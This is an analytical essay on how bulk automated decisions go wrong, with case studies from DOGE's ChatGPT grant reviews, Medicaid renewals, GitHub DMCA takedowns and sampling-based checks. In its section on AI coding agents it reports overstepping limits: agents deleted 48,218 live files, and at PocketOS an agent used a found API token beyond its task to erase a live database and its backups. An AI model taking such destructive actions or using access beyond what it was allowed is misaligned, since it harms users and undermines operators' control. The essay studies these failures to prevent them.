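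Grant holders had even less chance of identifying the cause. Their termination letters gave general reasons, such as a change in the agency's priorities, and did not mention ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which described the use of AI. The prompt became known only when the government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026, nine months after the terminations.

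McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. In a passage that SDNY Blog quotes, she replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and she found that no one had meaningfully reviewed whether its rationales made sense. A more accurate model would not have made the terminations lawful, because the criterion itself was at fault, as in Robodebt. The government appealed in July, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

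### How a few words can change hundreds of answers

A prompt that sorts a list sets a cut-off, even if its writer does not think of it that way. Suppose an agency has 1,000 grants. Fifty exist mainly to promote diversity, 350 others mention a minority group or use a word like "inclusive" in passing, and 600 do neither. A model should flag about 50 grants if told to flag those whose main purpose is diversity, and about 400 if told to flag any that relate to diversity at all.

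The change of wording changes the result for 350 grants at once. If the official wanted only the 50, almost nine in ten of the flagged grants are false positives, even though the model answered the question correctly. Running the same prompt again would not expose the problem, because the model would probably flag nearly all of the same grants.

The NEH review resembles an accidental experiment on this effect. The agency had asked its staff whether grants promoted DEI, while Fox asked ChatGPT whether they related to it at all, and ChatGPT answered yes for about two thirds of the grants that staff had cleared. Part of the difference may come from replacing people with a model, so the comparison does not isolate the wording. A better test would put both questions to the same model about the same grants and count how many answers changed. With 1,162 short descriptions, this would cost very little.

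The required answer format can matter too. Fox asked for the yes or no first and the explanation afterwards. A language model writes from beginning to end, so unless it works through the problem before answering, it gives a verdict before it has written any reasons. The explanation then has to fit the verdict. This may be how the plastics project received a yes with an explanation that did not support it. Fox's format also had no option for "unclear", which would have been a reasonable answer for a description too short to settle the question.

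Revising a prompt can make its errors more one-sided. Lavingia said one section of the VA prompt probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. If people check only the contracts a model didn't flag, they will find only missed cancellations, and each correction will tend to make the model flag more contracts. Reviewers would also have had to read some of the flagged contracts to discover that the ceiling lifts had been wrongly flagged.

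Lavingia told the model to flag VA contracts connected with DEI, but it flagged very few for that reason, because the first pages of a contract are unlikely to mention the subject. The same undefined term had apparently led a model to flag hundreds of humanities grants. The effect of a phrase depends on the text the model reads alongside it, so a prompt that worked well on one list may fail on another.

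### Judging several items in one prompt

Fox and Lavingia both had the model judge items one at a time. Putting several items in the same prompt is often cheaper, because the instructions are sent only once per group. If the instructions are 300 words long and each item is 60 words, judging 1,000 items separately means sending 360,000 words. In groups of 20, the total falls to 75,000.

The drawback is that the items can influence each other. A language model generates each word from all the text before it, including its own earlier answers. By the time it reaches the fifteenth grant, that text includes 14 other grants and its verdicts on them. If most of those verdicts were yes, another yes may become more likely. A borderline grant may also seem more political in a group of chemistry archives than in a group of civil rights histories. A mistake on one item can therefore cause a mistake on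 the next, even if the two are unrelated.

Answers can also end up attached to the wrong items. Suppose a model judges 20 grants and skips the seventh. If software matches answers to grants only by order, grants 7 to 19 each receive the answer meant for the next one, and grant 20 receives none. If one grant in five deserves a yes and the yeses are scattered at random, each of those 13 misplaced answers has a 32% chance of being wrong, so about four will be wrong on average. Each answer may still be reasonable for the grant the model was reading. The software can detect the problem if the model has to repeat each grant's reference number next to its answer.

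Separate prompts remove both of these effects, but the errors are still correlated because every prompt contains the same instructions. Putting several items in one prompt adds a second source of correlation, among the items that share it. An organisation can measure this second source by running the list twice more, once in the original order and once shuffled. If shuffling changes many more answers than repeating the run does, neighbouring items are affecting the verdicts.

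McMahon wrote that ChatGPT might have inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that the men wanted reasons to label grants as DEI, and supplied them. It could have inferred this from repetition only if the earlier requests were still in the conversation. If Fox's method started a new conversation for each description, any such hint must have come from the wording of the question, and it would have been equally strong for all 1,162 grants.

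### When a command reaches further than the judgment

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes it. The agent was repairing software for analysing past stock-options prices and completed most of its tasks. It deleted the files when it rebuilt a test environment, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

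The test environment contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but hold no files of their own and point to folders elsewhere. Suppose a test folder contains a junction called "data" that points to the project's live data, so the developer can run tests without copying it. To delete the test folder safely, a program should remove the junction and leave the live data alone. If the program treats the junction as a real folder, it follows the link and deletes all the live data.

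That is reportedly what happened here. Rebuilding the test environment was part of the job, and a person who read a command to clear the test folder might well have approved it. The selector, "everything in this folder", sounds narrow, but what it covered depended on where the links led. The agent also damaged the records kept by Git, a tool that stores earlier versions of a project, so the developer could not recover the files' history. Other developers pointed out that a remote backup would have limited the loss.

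At that speed, the agent deleted about 470 files a second. If the developer had noticed after 30 seconds and stopped it at once, about 14,000 files would have been gone. In terms of the earlier formula for harm, the agent reached so many items per hour that even a very short delay did great damage.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in a similar way on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software that customers do not use. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That storage was tied to the live database, and a single request erased the database and its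 backups in nine seconds.

Two things widened the set of items that the agent's request deleted. First, the agent had found an API token, a string of characters that works like a key, in a file unrelated to its task. The token allowed it to delete live storage, which it did not need to do to repair a test version. Railway's system checked whether the token was valid but could not detect that the agent's task concerned only the test version. Second, the request targeted a container instead of individual records. Deleting a container deletes everything inside it, so one request removed every reservation and customer record it held. Crane said the backups were stored close enough to the main database to be deleted too.

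| Case | What the judgment concerned | What the command reached | What widened the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian, 2022 (no model) | An outdated app | 883 whole customer sites | Site IDs in place of app IDs |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A credential problem in a test version | The live database and its backups | A token with broad powers, used on a shared container |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | A test environment | 48,218 live files | Links treated as folders |

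Crane said he had given the agent explicit safety rules and was using the best model on the market. Such rules can make an agent less likely to send a harmful request, but they do not block the request once it is sent. Only the token's permissions and Railway's own checks could have blocked the deletion, and according to Crane, Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had not understood the command. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible apology without any reliable record of what led to its earlier choices. Many headlines nevertheless treated it as a confession. The sequence of requests and the token's permissions are better evidence.

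The lasting damage was smaller than the first reports suggested. Railway told Live Science that it had restored the data and that it keeps disaster backups as well as user backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a summary labeled as AI-generated, puts the outage at 30 hours. In the meantime, some rental firms could not find records for customers who had come to collect a car. As at Atlassian, most of the harm built up after the deletion had finished.

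Checking an agent's judgments would not have revealed either problem in advance. A reviewer who reads 50 of a model's answers will probably notice if it misreads DEI. But a reviewer who looked through the test folder's own files would have found nothing worth keeping, because the live files were not on the list. To find them, the reviewer would have needed to see every file the command would reach after following the links. Such previews, and limits on what an agent can delete, belong with the other methods of stopping and undoing a bulk action.

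### How often agents do this

The two deletions became known because the people affected wrote about them online. Someone whose agent tidies a folder correctly has little reason to post about it, and a company that loses data may prefer to keep quiet. The accounts also come mainly from one side. The developer on Reddit has not been publicly identified, and the post is gone. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he told his story, and Railway had a reputation to protect when it replied.

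The cases therefore don't establish a failure rate per task, because the same number of public disasters is consistent with very different rates. Suppose two such disasters become public in a year. If agents carried out a billion tasks involving deletion and every disaster became public, the rate would be one in 500 million. If they carried out only ten million such tasks and 99% of disasters stayed private, there would have been 200 disasters, or one in every 50,000 tasks, which is 10,000 times the first rate.

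The government reviews have a similar limitation. The VA's prompt became public because a source leaked the code and Lavingia published a version of it, and the NEH's prompt became public because of a lawsuit. Other agencies may have sorted long lists with careful prompts and good results, but reporters would have had little reason to write about them.

Companies that provide agents are better placed to estimate the rate. They could count how many of their agents' tasks included a deletion, and in how many of those the user then restored files or complained. This count would still miss users who never noticed that a file was gone. The companies would also need to record the size of each loss, because otherwise a command that deletes 48,000 files and one that deletes a single file would each count as one failure.

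## How large should the unit of decision and action be?

Several of the actions described above affected more than the evidence covered. The agent at PocketOS, for example, ran into a credential problem in a test version and deleted a container that held the live database. To describe this kind of mistake, it helps to compare the unit of action with the unit of evidence, which is what the evidence is about, and the unit of decision, which is what someone judges.

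Suppose an online marketplace finds a counterfeit watch in a shop with 400 listings. If it concludes from that one listing that the seller is a counterfeiter and closes the shop, it removes up to 399 honest listings along with the bad one, even though it was right about the watch. YouTube's terminations of linked channels went further, since a violation on one channel could lead YouTube to terminate another.

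A larger unit also has more chances to set off a false alarm. If each item has a probability q of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, the probability of at least one among m items is:

1 − (1 − q)^m

If each listing has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest shop with 400 listings has a 98% chance of at least one. A marketplace that closed shops after a single alarm would close nearly every large honest shop. Correlated errors would do less damage under this rule, because false alarms that cluster in a few shops leave the others open.

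### The Medicaid renewal error

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) covers children whose families earn somewhat too much to qualify for it. States run both under federal rules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, states received extra federal money for keeping people enrolled in Medicaid. When that arrangement ended in 2023, they had to resume checking who was still eligible.

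A state must first try to renew each person's Medicaid or CHIP cover automatically, using information it already has, such as wage records. If that isn't enough, the state sends a form, which people usually have at least 30 days to return. In some states, the computer systems tested whole households. If one member failed the automatic check, the state sent a form covering everyone, and if nobody returned it, everyone lost cover. In a letter of 30 August 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, told states to correct this. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) attributes the error to incorrect programming and other state procedures. The case involved fixed eligibility rules and no learned model.

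Children were the most common victims because they qualify at higher incomes than their parents. In most states the income limit for adults is at or below 133% of the federal poverty level, while the median limit for children is 255%. The gap is wider in Wyoming, where the limits are 200% for children and 48% for parents, according to Axios' *Biden admin warns states about kids losing Medicaid coverage* (2023).

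CMS attached worked examples for families of two and three, which extend easily to a family of four. Such a family could be a mother, a father and two children in a state where the income limit is 133% of the poverty level for adults and 250% for children. In one version, the family's income is 200% of the poverty level. In the other, it is 90%, so all four qualify on income, but the state needs another document from the father. Nobody returns the form in either version.

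| | Testing each person | Testing the household |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 200% | The parents lose cover and the children keep it | All four lose cover |
| Income of 90%, father's document missing | The father loses cover and the other three keep it | All four lose cover |

The household test wrongly removes two people in the first version and three in the second, even though the state already had enough information to renew them. The unreturned form was also poor evidence about the children. Parents who know they earn too much for Medicaid have little reason to fill in a form, but their children may still qualify.

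Only the eligibility test had to be separate for each person, and the household was a reasonable unit for other parts of the process. States use the household's income to test each member, and CMS allows them to process a family's renewals together and send one letter with all the results.

By 21 September, 30 states had reported the error, and nearly 500,000 people were due to regain cover, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). Nevada and Pennsylvania each identified more than 100,000 people. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2023) pointed out that the national total did not include Texas. Maryland Matters (2023) reports that Maryland reinstated 5,153 children.

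Many states had not known that household renewals were a problem, according to Axios. The problem could easily have gone unnoticed in a state's own records, since each family's file would show that the state had sent a form and received no reply. A reviewer would notice the error only by asking which family members needed to reply.

### Suspicion of a whole group

The states ignored evidence they held about individual children. Officials can also act against a group without evidence about most of its members. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials extended their suspicion of a childcare agency to all the parents who used it.

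This is a mistake even when the suspicion is well founded. Suppose that 1% of all parents claim childcare benefit dishonestly, but 10% of the 200 parents at one agency do. A parent at that agency is ten times as likely as average to be dishonest, so officials have good reason to check those parents first. But if they stop all 200 payments before checking, they take money from 180 honest families. The parents may even be victims, if the agency has been inflating its invoices without telling them. To tell the 20 dishonest families from the 180 honest ones, officials need evidence about each family, such as its contract and proof of what it paid.

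### One copyright notice and 8,100 repositories

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories. Users can copy a repository, creating a fork, and a repository and its forks together make up a network. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a release. The code contained nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), and Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. Developers copied the code to GitHub within hours. Anthropic's lawyers responded with a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law under which copyright owners can have infringing material removed from websites.

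PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. Some were forks of a repository that Anthropic had published and contained none of the leaked code. One held only documentation, examples and "skills", which are instructions for the agent. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said these takedowns were unintentional and that the company was working with GitHub to fix them. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, writes that within hours the request covered only one repository and 96 forks. The corrected request therefore left out about 8,000 repositories, almost 99% of those disabled. The true error rate may be lower, because Anthropic may have decided not to pursue some forks that did contain leaked code.

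People, not a model, made this decision. Anthropic's lawyers wrote the notice, and GitHub applied a written policy. According to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, the company does not normally disable forks along with the original repository, because forks belong to different users who may have changed them. But GitHub may disable a whole network of more than 100 repositories if the copyright owner swears to having reviewed a representative number of forks and to believing that "all or most" infringe as much as the original. GitHub does not investigate the forks itself.

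A statement that "most" forks infringe can be true and still lead to many mistakes. If 90% of the forks in a network of 8,100 infringe, disabling the whole network also takes down 810 that don't. In Anthropic's case, the network apparently also included forks of the company's own public repository, so even an accurate review of the leaked copies would have been a poor guide to the rest.

Until 2014, when GitHub disabled a repository, it automatically disabled all the forks too. It moved to a smaller unit that year, when *A Better DMCA Process* announced that copyright owners would have to investigate and name each fork. The exception brings back the larger unit for the largest networks of forks, where a mistake does the most damage.

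Bulk notices now seem to account for a large share of GitHub's takedowns. In 2025 the company processed 2,661 notices affecting 47,228 repositories, and nearly half of those repositories came down in two months, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. A single notice in November 2026 affected more than twice as many repositories as all the 2025 notices combined. It listed four files from a program that unlocks paid features in Wand, an app for cheating in single-player games, and GitHub processed it against a network of 102,000 repositories, according to Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*.

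The claim that most forks infringed was more plausible here than in Anthropic's case. The project told users to fork it to build the program, so most forks were probably unaltered copies. The developer deleted the four files, and the original repository was online later that month, but at least some older forks were still disabled.

### When smaller units do not help

Deciding each item separately leaves any shared cause of error in place. ChatGPT gave each humanities grant its own answer, but every answer depended on the same undefined term.

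Suppose ten shops on the marketplace each sell 100 handbags, of which 30 are counterfeit. Closing all ten shops removes 700 genuine bags. If a model judges the 1,000 bags one at a time instead, the result depends on what evidence the model has and how the marketplace defines a counterfeit:

| Method | Decisions | Genuine bags removed |
|---|---|---|
| Close every suspect shop | 10 | 700 |
| Judge each bag from the shop's record | 1,000 | 700 |
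| Judge each bag by its price | 1,000 | 400 |
| Judge each bag from its own photographs and receipts | 1,000 | 35 |

A model that sees only the shop's record can't tell one bag from another, so it removes them all and makes 100 times as many decisions to do so. Judging by price uses a fact about each bag but relies on a wrong definition. If 400 of the genuine bags are cheap because they are second-hand, the model removes all 400, and its mistakes are as closely correlated as before. The last row assumes that photographs and receipts mislead the model on 5% of genuine bags. Those 35 errors may still share a cause, such as a style of receipt that the model misreads, but there are far fewer of them.

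A unit of decision can even be smaller than the unit of evidence. Robodebt calculated a separate benefit for each fortnight, often from a single figure for the year's earnings, and MiDAS spread quarterly wages over weeks. Dividing a total evenly makes the calculation look more detailed but adds no information about when someone earned the money.

The marketplace could test for this problem by showing the model the same bag under the names of different shops. If the verdict changes with the name, it depends partly on the shop. The marketplace could also check how much verdicts vary within each shop. If every bag in a shop receives the same verdict, either the bags are all alike or the verdicts don't reflect their differences.

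Smaller units would have helped in the Medicaid case because the states already had the information they needed to determine each child's eligibility. Someone could also have checked each GitHub fork by comparing its files with the leaked ones.

### Severity is also a matter of degree

An organisation can limit damage by choosing a milder action as well as a smaller unit. It can warn a user, pause one activity, suspend the account or delete it. In the earlier formula for harm, a milder action reduces the harm per item, even if the number of items stays the same.

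GitHub uses steps of this kind. It cannot disable a single file, but a repository's owner can edit or remove one, so when a complaint concerns only part of a repository, GitHub gives the owner about one business day to make changes. If the owner does nothing, GitHub disables the repository, and it may close the accounts of people who infringe repeatedly. But when a notice alleges that an entire repository infringes, as Anthropic's did, GitHub does not offer the owner this chance. The broadest claims therefore lead to takedowns fastest, although a mistake in them does more harm than a mistake about one file.

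How severe an action should be depends on how likely the judgment behind it is to be right. In this invented example, a scam account causes £100 of losses if a platform leaves it alone. More severe actions prevent more of those losses but do more harm if the user is honest.

| Step | Losses prevented if the account is a scam | Harm if the user is honest | Best step when the probability of a scam is |
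|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | £10 | £0.50 | 5–8% |
| Pause | £60 | £5 | 8–54% |
| Suspension | £90 | £40 | 54–97% |
| Deletion | £100 | £400 | above 97% |

A stronger step is better when the extra loss it prevents outweighs the extra cost to honest users, with each weighted by its probability. Suspension prevents £30 more than a pause and costs an honest user £35 more. If p is the probability of a scam, suspension is better when 30p is greater than 35(1−p), or when p is above about 54%. Deletion prevents only another £10 and costs an honest user another £360, so it is better than suspension only when a scam is nearly certain.

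These thresholds compare average costs, which can be misleading when errors are correlated. According to the table, a rule that is right 98% of the time justifies deletion. But if that rule is wrong about every account in one batch out of 50, deleting a bad batch of 10,000 accounts does £4 million of harm, while suspending them does £400,000. A platform that cannot absorb the larger loss should stop at suspension, even though deletion is slightly better on average.

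Milder steps also give people time to reply, and a reply can supply evidence about an individual item that the first decision lacked. This protection is lost if the next step follows automatically when nobody replies. The Medicaid form gave families a warning, but an unreturned form led to loss of cover without anyone checking whether the children were eligible. A better process would require new evidence before a more severe step. It would also have to carry out the chosen step correctly, unlike Discord's, where a bug turned a pause into a ban.

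Even a temporary action can have serious effects. Pausing someone's uploads for a day is usually a nuisance, but a child who loses health cover for a day may miss treatment.

### The case for larger units

Sometimes the evidence concerns a group of accounts. Suppose 300 accounts post the same 40 messages in the same order, seconds apart. Each might look ordinary to a reviewer who saw it alone, because seeing the coordination requires comparing them. A platform that judged every account separately would lose its best evidence and could miss a network like the one Google removed from YouTube.

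Acting against the whole group is reasonable here, provided there is evidence that each individual account belongs to it. Posting the same 40 messages in the same order is strong evidence, while sharing an internet address is weak evidence, since thousands of students may use one university's connection. The platform can therefore make one decision about what the network is doing and a separate decision about who is in it.

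The time needed to review items individually is another argument for larger units. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each repository, checking the 8,100 in the Claude Code case would take 675 hours, during which the leaked code would keep spreading. Checking 102,000 would take 8,500 hours, or more than four years of one person's work. But software could do part of this work. Git, the system that GitHub's repositories use, identifies each file by a fingerprint of its contents. Software could have compared those fingerprints with those of the leaked files to find the forks that contained no exact copy. People would then have needed to check only those forks for altered copies.

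GitHub has little financial reason to make such checks. Following the notice procedure protects it from liability for its users' infringement, for which damages can reach $150,000 per claim. The copyright owner gains from a broad notice because it catches more copies. Mistakes mostly harm the users, who may have to wait 10 to 14 days for GitHub to restore a repository after they dispute a takedown. The larger unit may therefore benefit both GitHub and the copyright owner but do more harm overall. In the Medicaid case, the federal government reduced a similar incentive problem by offering to pay 90% of the cost of approved changes to states' systems.

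Larger units can also be fairer. Suppose 96 forks are exact copies, and reviewers who judge them separately get about 5% wrong. About five owners would get a different result from the others for no good reason. One decision about all 96 would treat their owners alike and lose no evidence about the contents, which are identical. But the owners' circumstances may differ. One may have a licence to use the code, and another may be quoting a small part of it in a way that copyright law permits.

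The best unit can also depend on which mistake is worse. CMS told states to restore coverage to the individuals who had wrongly lost it, but any state that could not quickly identify them had to reinstate the whole household. Some parents who no longer qualified would therefore regain coverage. CMS accepted this because the alternative was to leave eligible children uninsured while states identified them.

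## How many items must be checked, and how should they be chosen?

Checking every item in a large batch is often too slow. At five minutes per item, a batch of 24,000 would take one reviewer 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, while a sample of 300 would take 25 hours. The best time to check a sample is after the list of decisions is complete but before anyone carries them out, because the organisation can still correct errors before they harm anyone.

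The simplest choice is a random sample, in which every item has the same chance of being selected. If reviewers take the items at the top of the list or pick ones that look interesting, the sample is not random and the calculations below do not apply.

### What a sample without errors shows

If reviewers check 300 random items and find no errors, the batch may still contain some. If one item in 1,000 were wrong, about three in four samples of that size would contain no errors.

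To find how high the rate could be, call it p. The probability that one random item is correct is 1 − p, so the probability that n items are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a sample without errors would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and:

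upper limit ≈ 3/n

For 300 checks the 3/n limit is 1%, which is 240 people in a batch of 24,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. Some textbooks use a stricter limit. The University of York's teaching notes replace 0.05 with 0.025, which turns 3/n into about 3.7/n and raises the limit for 300 checks to 1.2%.

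| Checks, all without errors | Upper limit on the error rate | People in a batch of 24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2,400 |
| 100 | 3% | 720 |
| 300 | 1% | 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 72 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 24 |

Batch size hardly affects the percentage limit. For a batch of 2.4 million people, 300 checks without errors also give a limit of 1%, but that is 24,000 people. An organisation should therefore decide how many wrongly affected people it could accept and use that number to work out the sample size.

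If the reviewers find six errors in 300 checks, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, which would mean errors affecting 480 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or from about 180 people to 1,030. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many checks, but the organisation may not need that precision. If even 180 mistakes would be too many, it can decide not to go ahead without checking more.

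### Correlated errors and random samples

A random sample of a batch is still reliable when the batch's errors are correlated, however low its effective number of decisions is. Suppose that 480 of the 24,000 decisions are wrong, all because of one office's records, and that they sit together at the end of the list. A random sample of 300 will contain six of them on average, just as it would if they were scattered, because every decision is equally likely to be drawn wherever it is in the list.

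Correlation does cause trouble when reviewers don't pick items individually at random. If they checked the first 300 items on this list, they would find no errors. If they saved effort by picking ten offices at random and checking 30 files from each, they would learn less than from 300 files picked at random across all offices. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same office, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, so the 300 checks would provide about as much information as 77 random ones.

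Using an earlier batch to judge a later one is riskier still. Atlassian's deletion script had worked on 30 sites before the company ran it with the wrong ID numbers. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 10% on the error rate after those 30 successes, but the error rate in the later run was 100%.

*Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), an industrial standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is meant for a continuing series of batches that one producer makes with one process. If there are several processes, the inspector has to treat each one separately. In bulk actions, it is best to treat a new model version, a reworded prompt or a different source of data as a new process, even if the system keeps its name.

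### Small groups

A random sample can measure the overall error rate well and still miss a group for whom the action is nearly always wrong. In one real case, 800 of the 23,794 people in a batch were affected, or about 3.4%. The probability that a random sample of 50 contains none of them is (1 − 800/23,794)^50, or 18%, and for a sample of 100 it is about 3%.

Finding one member of the group may not be enough, because a reviewer who sees a single error may attribute it to chance. Two or three similar errors are much more likely to make someone look for a common cause, but about half of all samples of 50 would contain no more than one of the 800.

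The 3/n rule can also be reversed to find how many items to check. A sample has a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group if its size is about 3 divided by the group's share of the batch. That is 89 checks for the 800 people and about 890 for a group of 80.

A stratified sample avoids this problem by drawing separately from each group. Suppose 1,000 of an agency's 24,000 claimants are paid weekly and the rest monthly. A random sample of 300 would include only about 12 or 13 people on weekly pay. The agency could instead check 150 from each group. If it finds three errors in the monthly group and 60 in the weekly group, the error rates are 2% and 40%, and it has found a fault in how the rule treats weekly pay.

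To estimate the overall error rate, the agency must weight each group by its share of the batch. The batch has about 460 errors among the 23,000 people on monthly pay and 400 among the 1,000 on weekly pay, so 3.6% of it is wrong. Dividing the 63 errors found by the 300 checks would give 21%, which is far too high because weekly claimants make up half the sample but only 4% of the batch.

Not every division into groups has this advantage. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), a US military standard, tells inspectors to sample each part of a batch in proportion to its size, where appropriate. This guarantees that the sample includes the 12 or 13 people on weekly pay. But even if 12 were checked and all were correct, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 22%. Small groups need more than their proportional share of the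 checks, which makes the result for everyone else somewhat less precise.

Stratifying also requires someone to think of the group and have data that identifies it. If the agency's files do not record how often people are paid, it cannot draw a separate sample of weekly claimants. In the Medicaid case, many states did not know that testing whole households was a problem, so they had no reason to sample families whose members qualified at different incomes. Keeping part of the sample purely random gives groups nobody thought of some chance of appearing. Staff who handle complaints may also know of unusual cases that the people who wrote the rule have never seen.

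### A complete plan from manufacturing

Manufacturers use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts without testing every one. An inspector checks a random sample and accepts the batch if the number of faulty items is no higher than a set limit. The 1963 military standard for this method also covers data, records and administrative procedures, and ISO lists administrative procedures among the uses of the 2026 edition of its standard.

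For a single batch that is not part of a series, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Inspection Procedures* (1995) reprints an ISO standard with plans for different batch sizes. One of them covers batches of 10,001 to 35,000 items for an organisation that wants to stop any batch in which 2% or more are wrong:

- Check 315 items chosen at random.
- Pass the batch if three or fewer are wrong.
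- Fail it if four or more are wrong.

This plan can pass a bad batch or fail a good one. Statisticians call the chance of passing a bad batch the consumer's risk, and in a bulk action it falls on the people affected. If exactly 2% of the items are wrong, the batch passes up to 12.3% of the time. The chance of failing a good batch is the producer's risk. If 0.437% of the items are wrong, the batch fails 5% of the time, and the organisation loses time on an unnecessary review.

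NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page from the handbook of the US standards agency, explains how to calculate such probabilities. The chance of finding exactly d errors in n checks is:

n! / [d! (n − d)!] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

Adding the results for d = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives the probability that the batch passes. This formula assumes that the batch is much larger than the sample. For a batch of 24,000, the plan works as follows:

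| True error rate | People wrongly affected | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.437% | 105 | 95% |
| 1% | 240 | 61% |
| 2% | 480 | 12% |
| 3% | 720 | 1% |

A batch with 240 mistakes is more likely to pass than to fail, so a pass does not mean the action is harmless. In one of the standard's examples, a buyer of screw packs for bookcase kits can tolerate a missing screw in 1% of packs. An agency that stops benefits should probably choose a much lower limit. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) is a newer edition of this standard, but the probabilities in the table depend only on the sample size and the pass limit.

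A smaller sample could stop bad batches just as reliably. If the reviewers checked 105 items and allowed no errors, a batch with a 2% error rate would again pass about 12% of the time. But a batch with a 0.437% error rate would now fail 37% of the time instead of 5%. The extra 210 checks mainly prevent unnecessary delays. The organisation can avoid some of these checks with a double plan, which starts with 200 checks and adds another 200 only if the first result is inconclusive.

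The standard also requires inspectors to reject any faulty item they find, even if the batch passes. A failed batch can be tested again only after someone has rechecked every item and corrected the faults, and the authority responsible for the inspection has agreed to a second test. Without this rule, an organisation could keep drawing new samples until one passed. With five attempts, a batch with a 2% error rate would have a 48% chance of passing at least once.

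Rechecking failed batches can take far more work than sampling. In an example from NIST, inspectors sample 52 items from each batch of 10,000. If more than three are wrong, the batch fails, and they check every item and replace the faulty ones. They check 753 items per batch on average if 3% of items are wrong, and 8,854 if 12% are wrong. The error rate after these replacements is highest when about 6% of items are wrong at the start. Many batches at that level pass, while worse batches usually fail and get a full inspection.

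Sampling may be the wrong method for very serious faults. The military standard allows the authority to require inspection of every unit for critical defects, such as those likely to endanger people. A platform could likewise have someone examine every permanent ban for child sexual exploitation, while checking only a sample of spam removals.

Acceptance sampling is best at catching the widespread faults that make bulk actions damaging. If a rule is wrong for 11.8% of a batch, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 50 items has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one error. Rare errors, and errors confined to small groups, are much harder to catch.

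### Checking the items that were left alone

So far the samples have come from items an organisation plans to act on, so they can reveal only false positives. To find what the selector missed, someone must also check items it did not select.

Lawyers have long experience with this problem. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and there may be millions to search. Many firms use software that predicts which documents are relevant and shows the most promising ones to human reviewers. The reviewers' decisions train the software further, and the review stops when few relevant documents are turning up. A lawyer can then run an elusion test, which checks a random sample of the documents that nobody reviewed. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a January 2023 court order required such a test on documents that a company's search terms had not matched, according to FindLaw's text of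 a later ruling.

The test can be misleading if it covers only the discarded documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written for a professional association in this field, gives a made-up example with five million documents:

| | Reviewers said relevant | Reviewers said irrelevant | Nobody reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Documents sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
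| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents in total | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Sampling all three groups shows that the reviewers found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%. An elusion test alone would have suggested 250,000 of 330,000, or 76%. It would have counted as missed only the 80,000 relevant documents among the four million unreviewed, an estimate based on the 2% of the unreviewed sample that was relevant. It would not have shown that reviewers wrongly dismissed 300,000 relevant documents, or that 25,000 of those they accepted were irrelevant.

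The article's author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, and he chose numbers that make the gap large. But real reviews have produced similar gaps. In a 2024 comparison he cites, the elusion method suggested that a review had found 91% of the relevant documents, while the stratified method suggested 55%. In April 2025, the judge in a lawsuit over insulin prices ordered a company to sample the full set of documents instead of relying on an elusion test.

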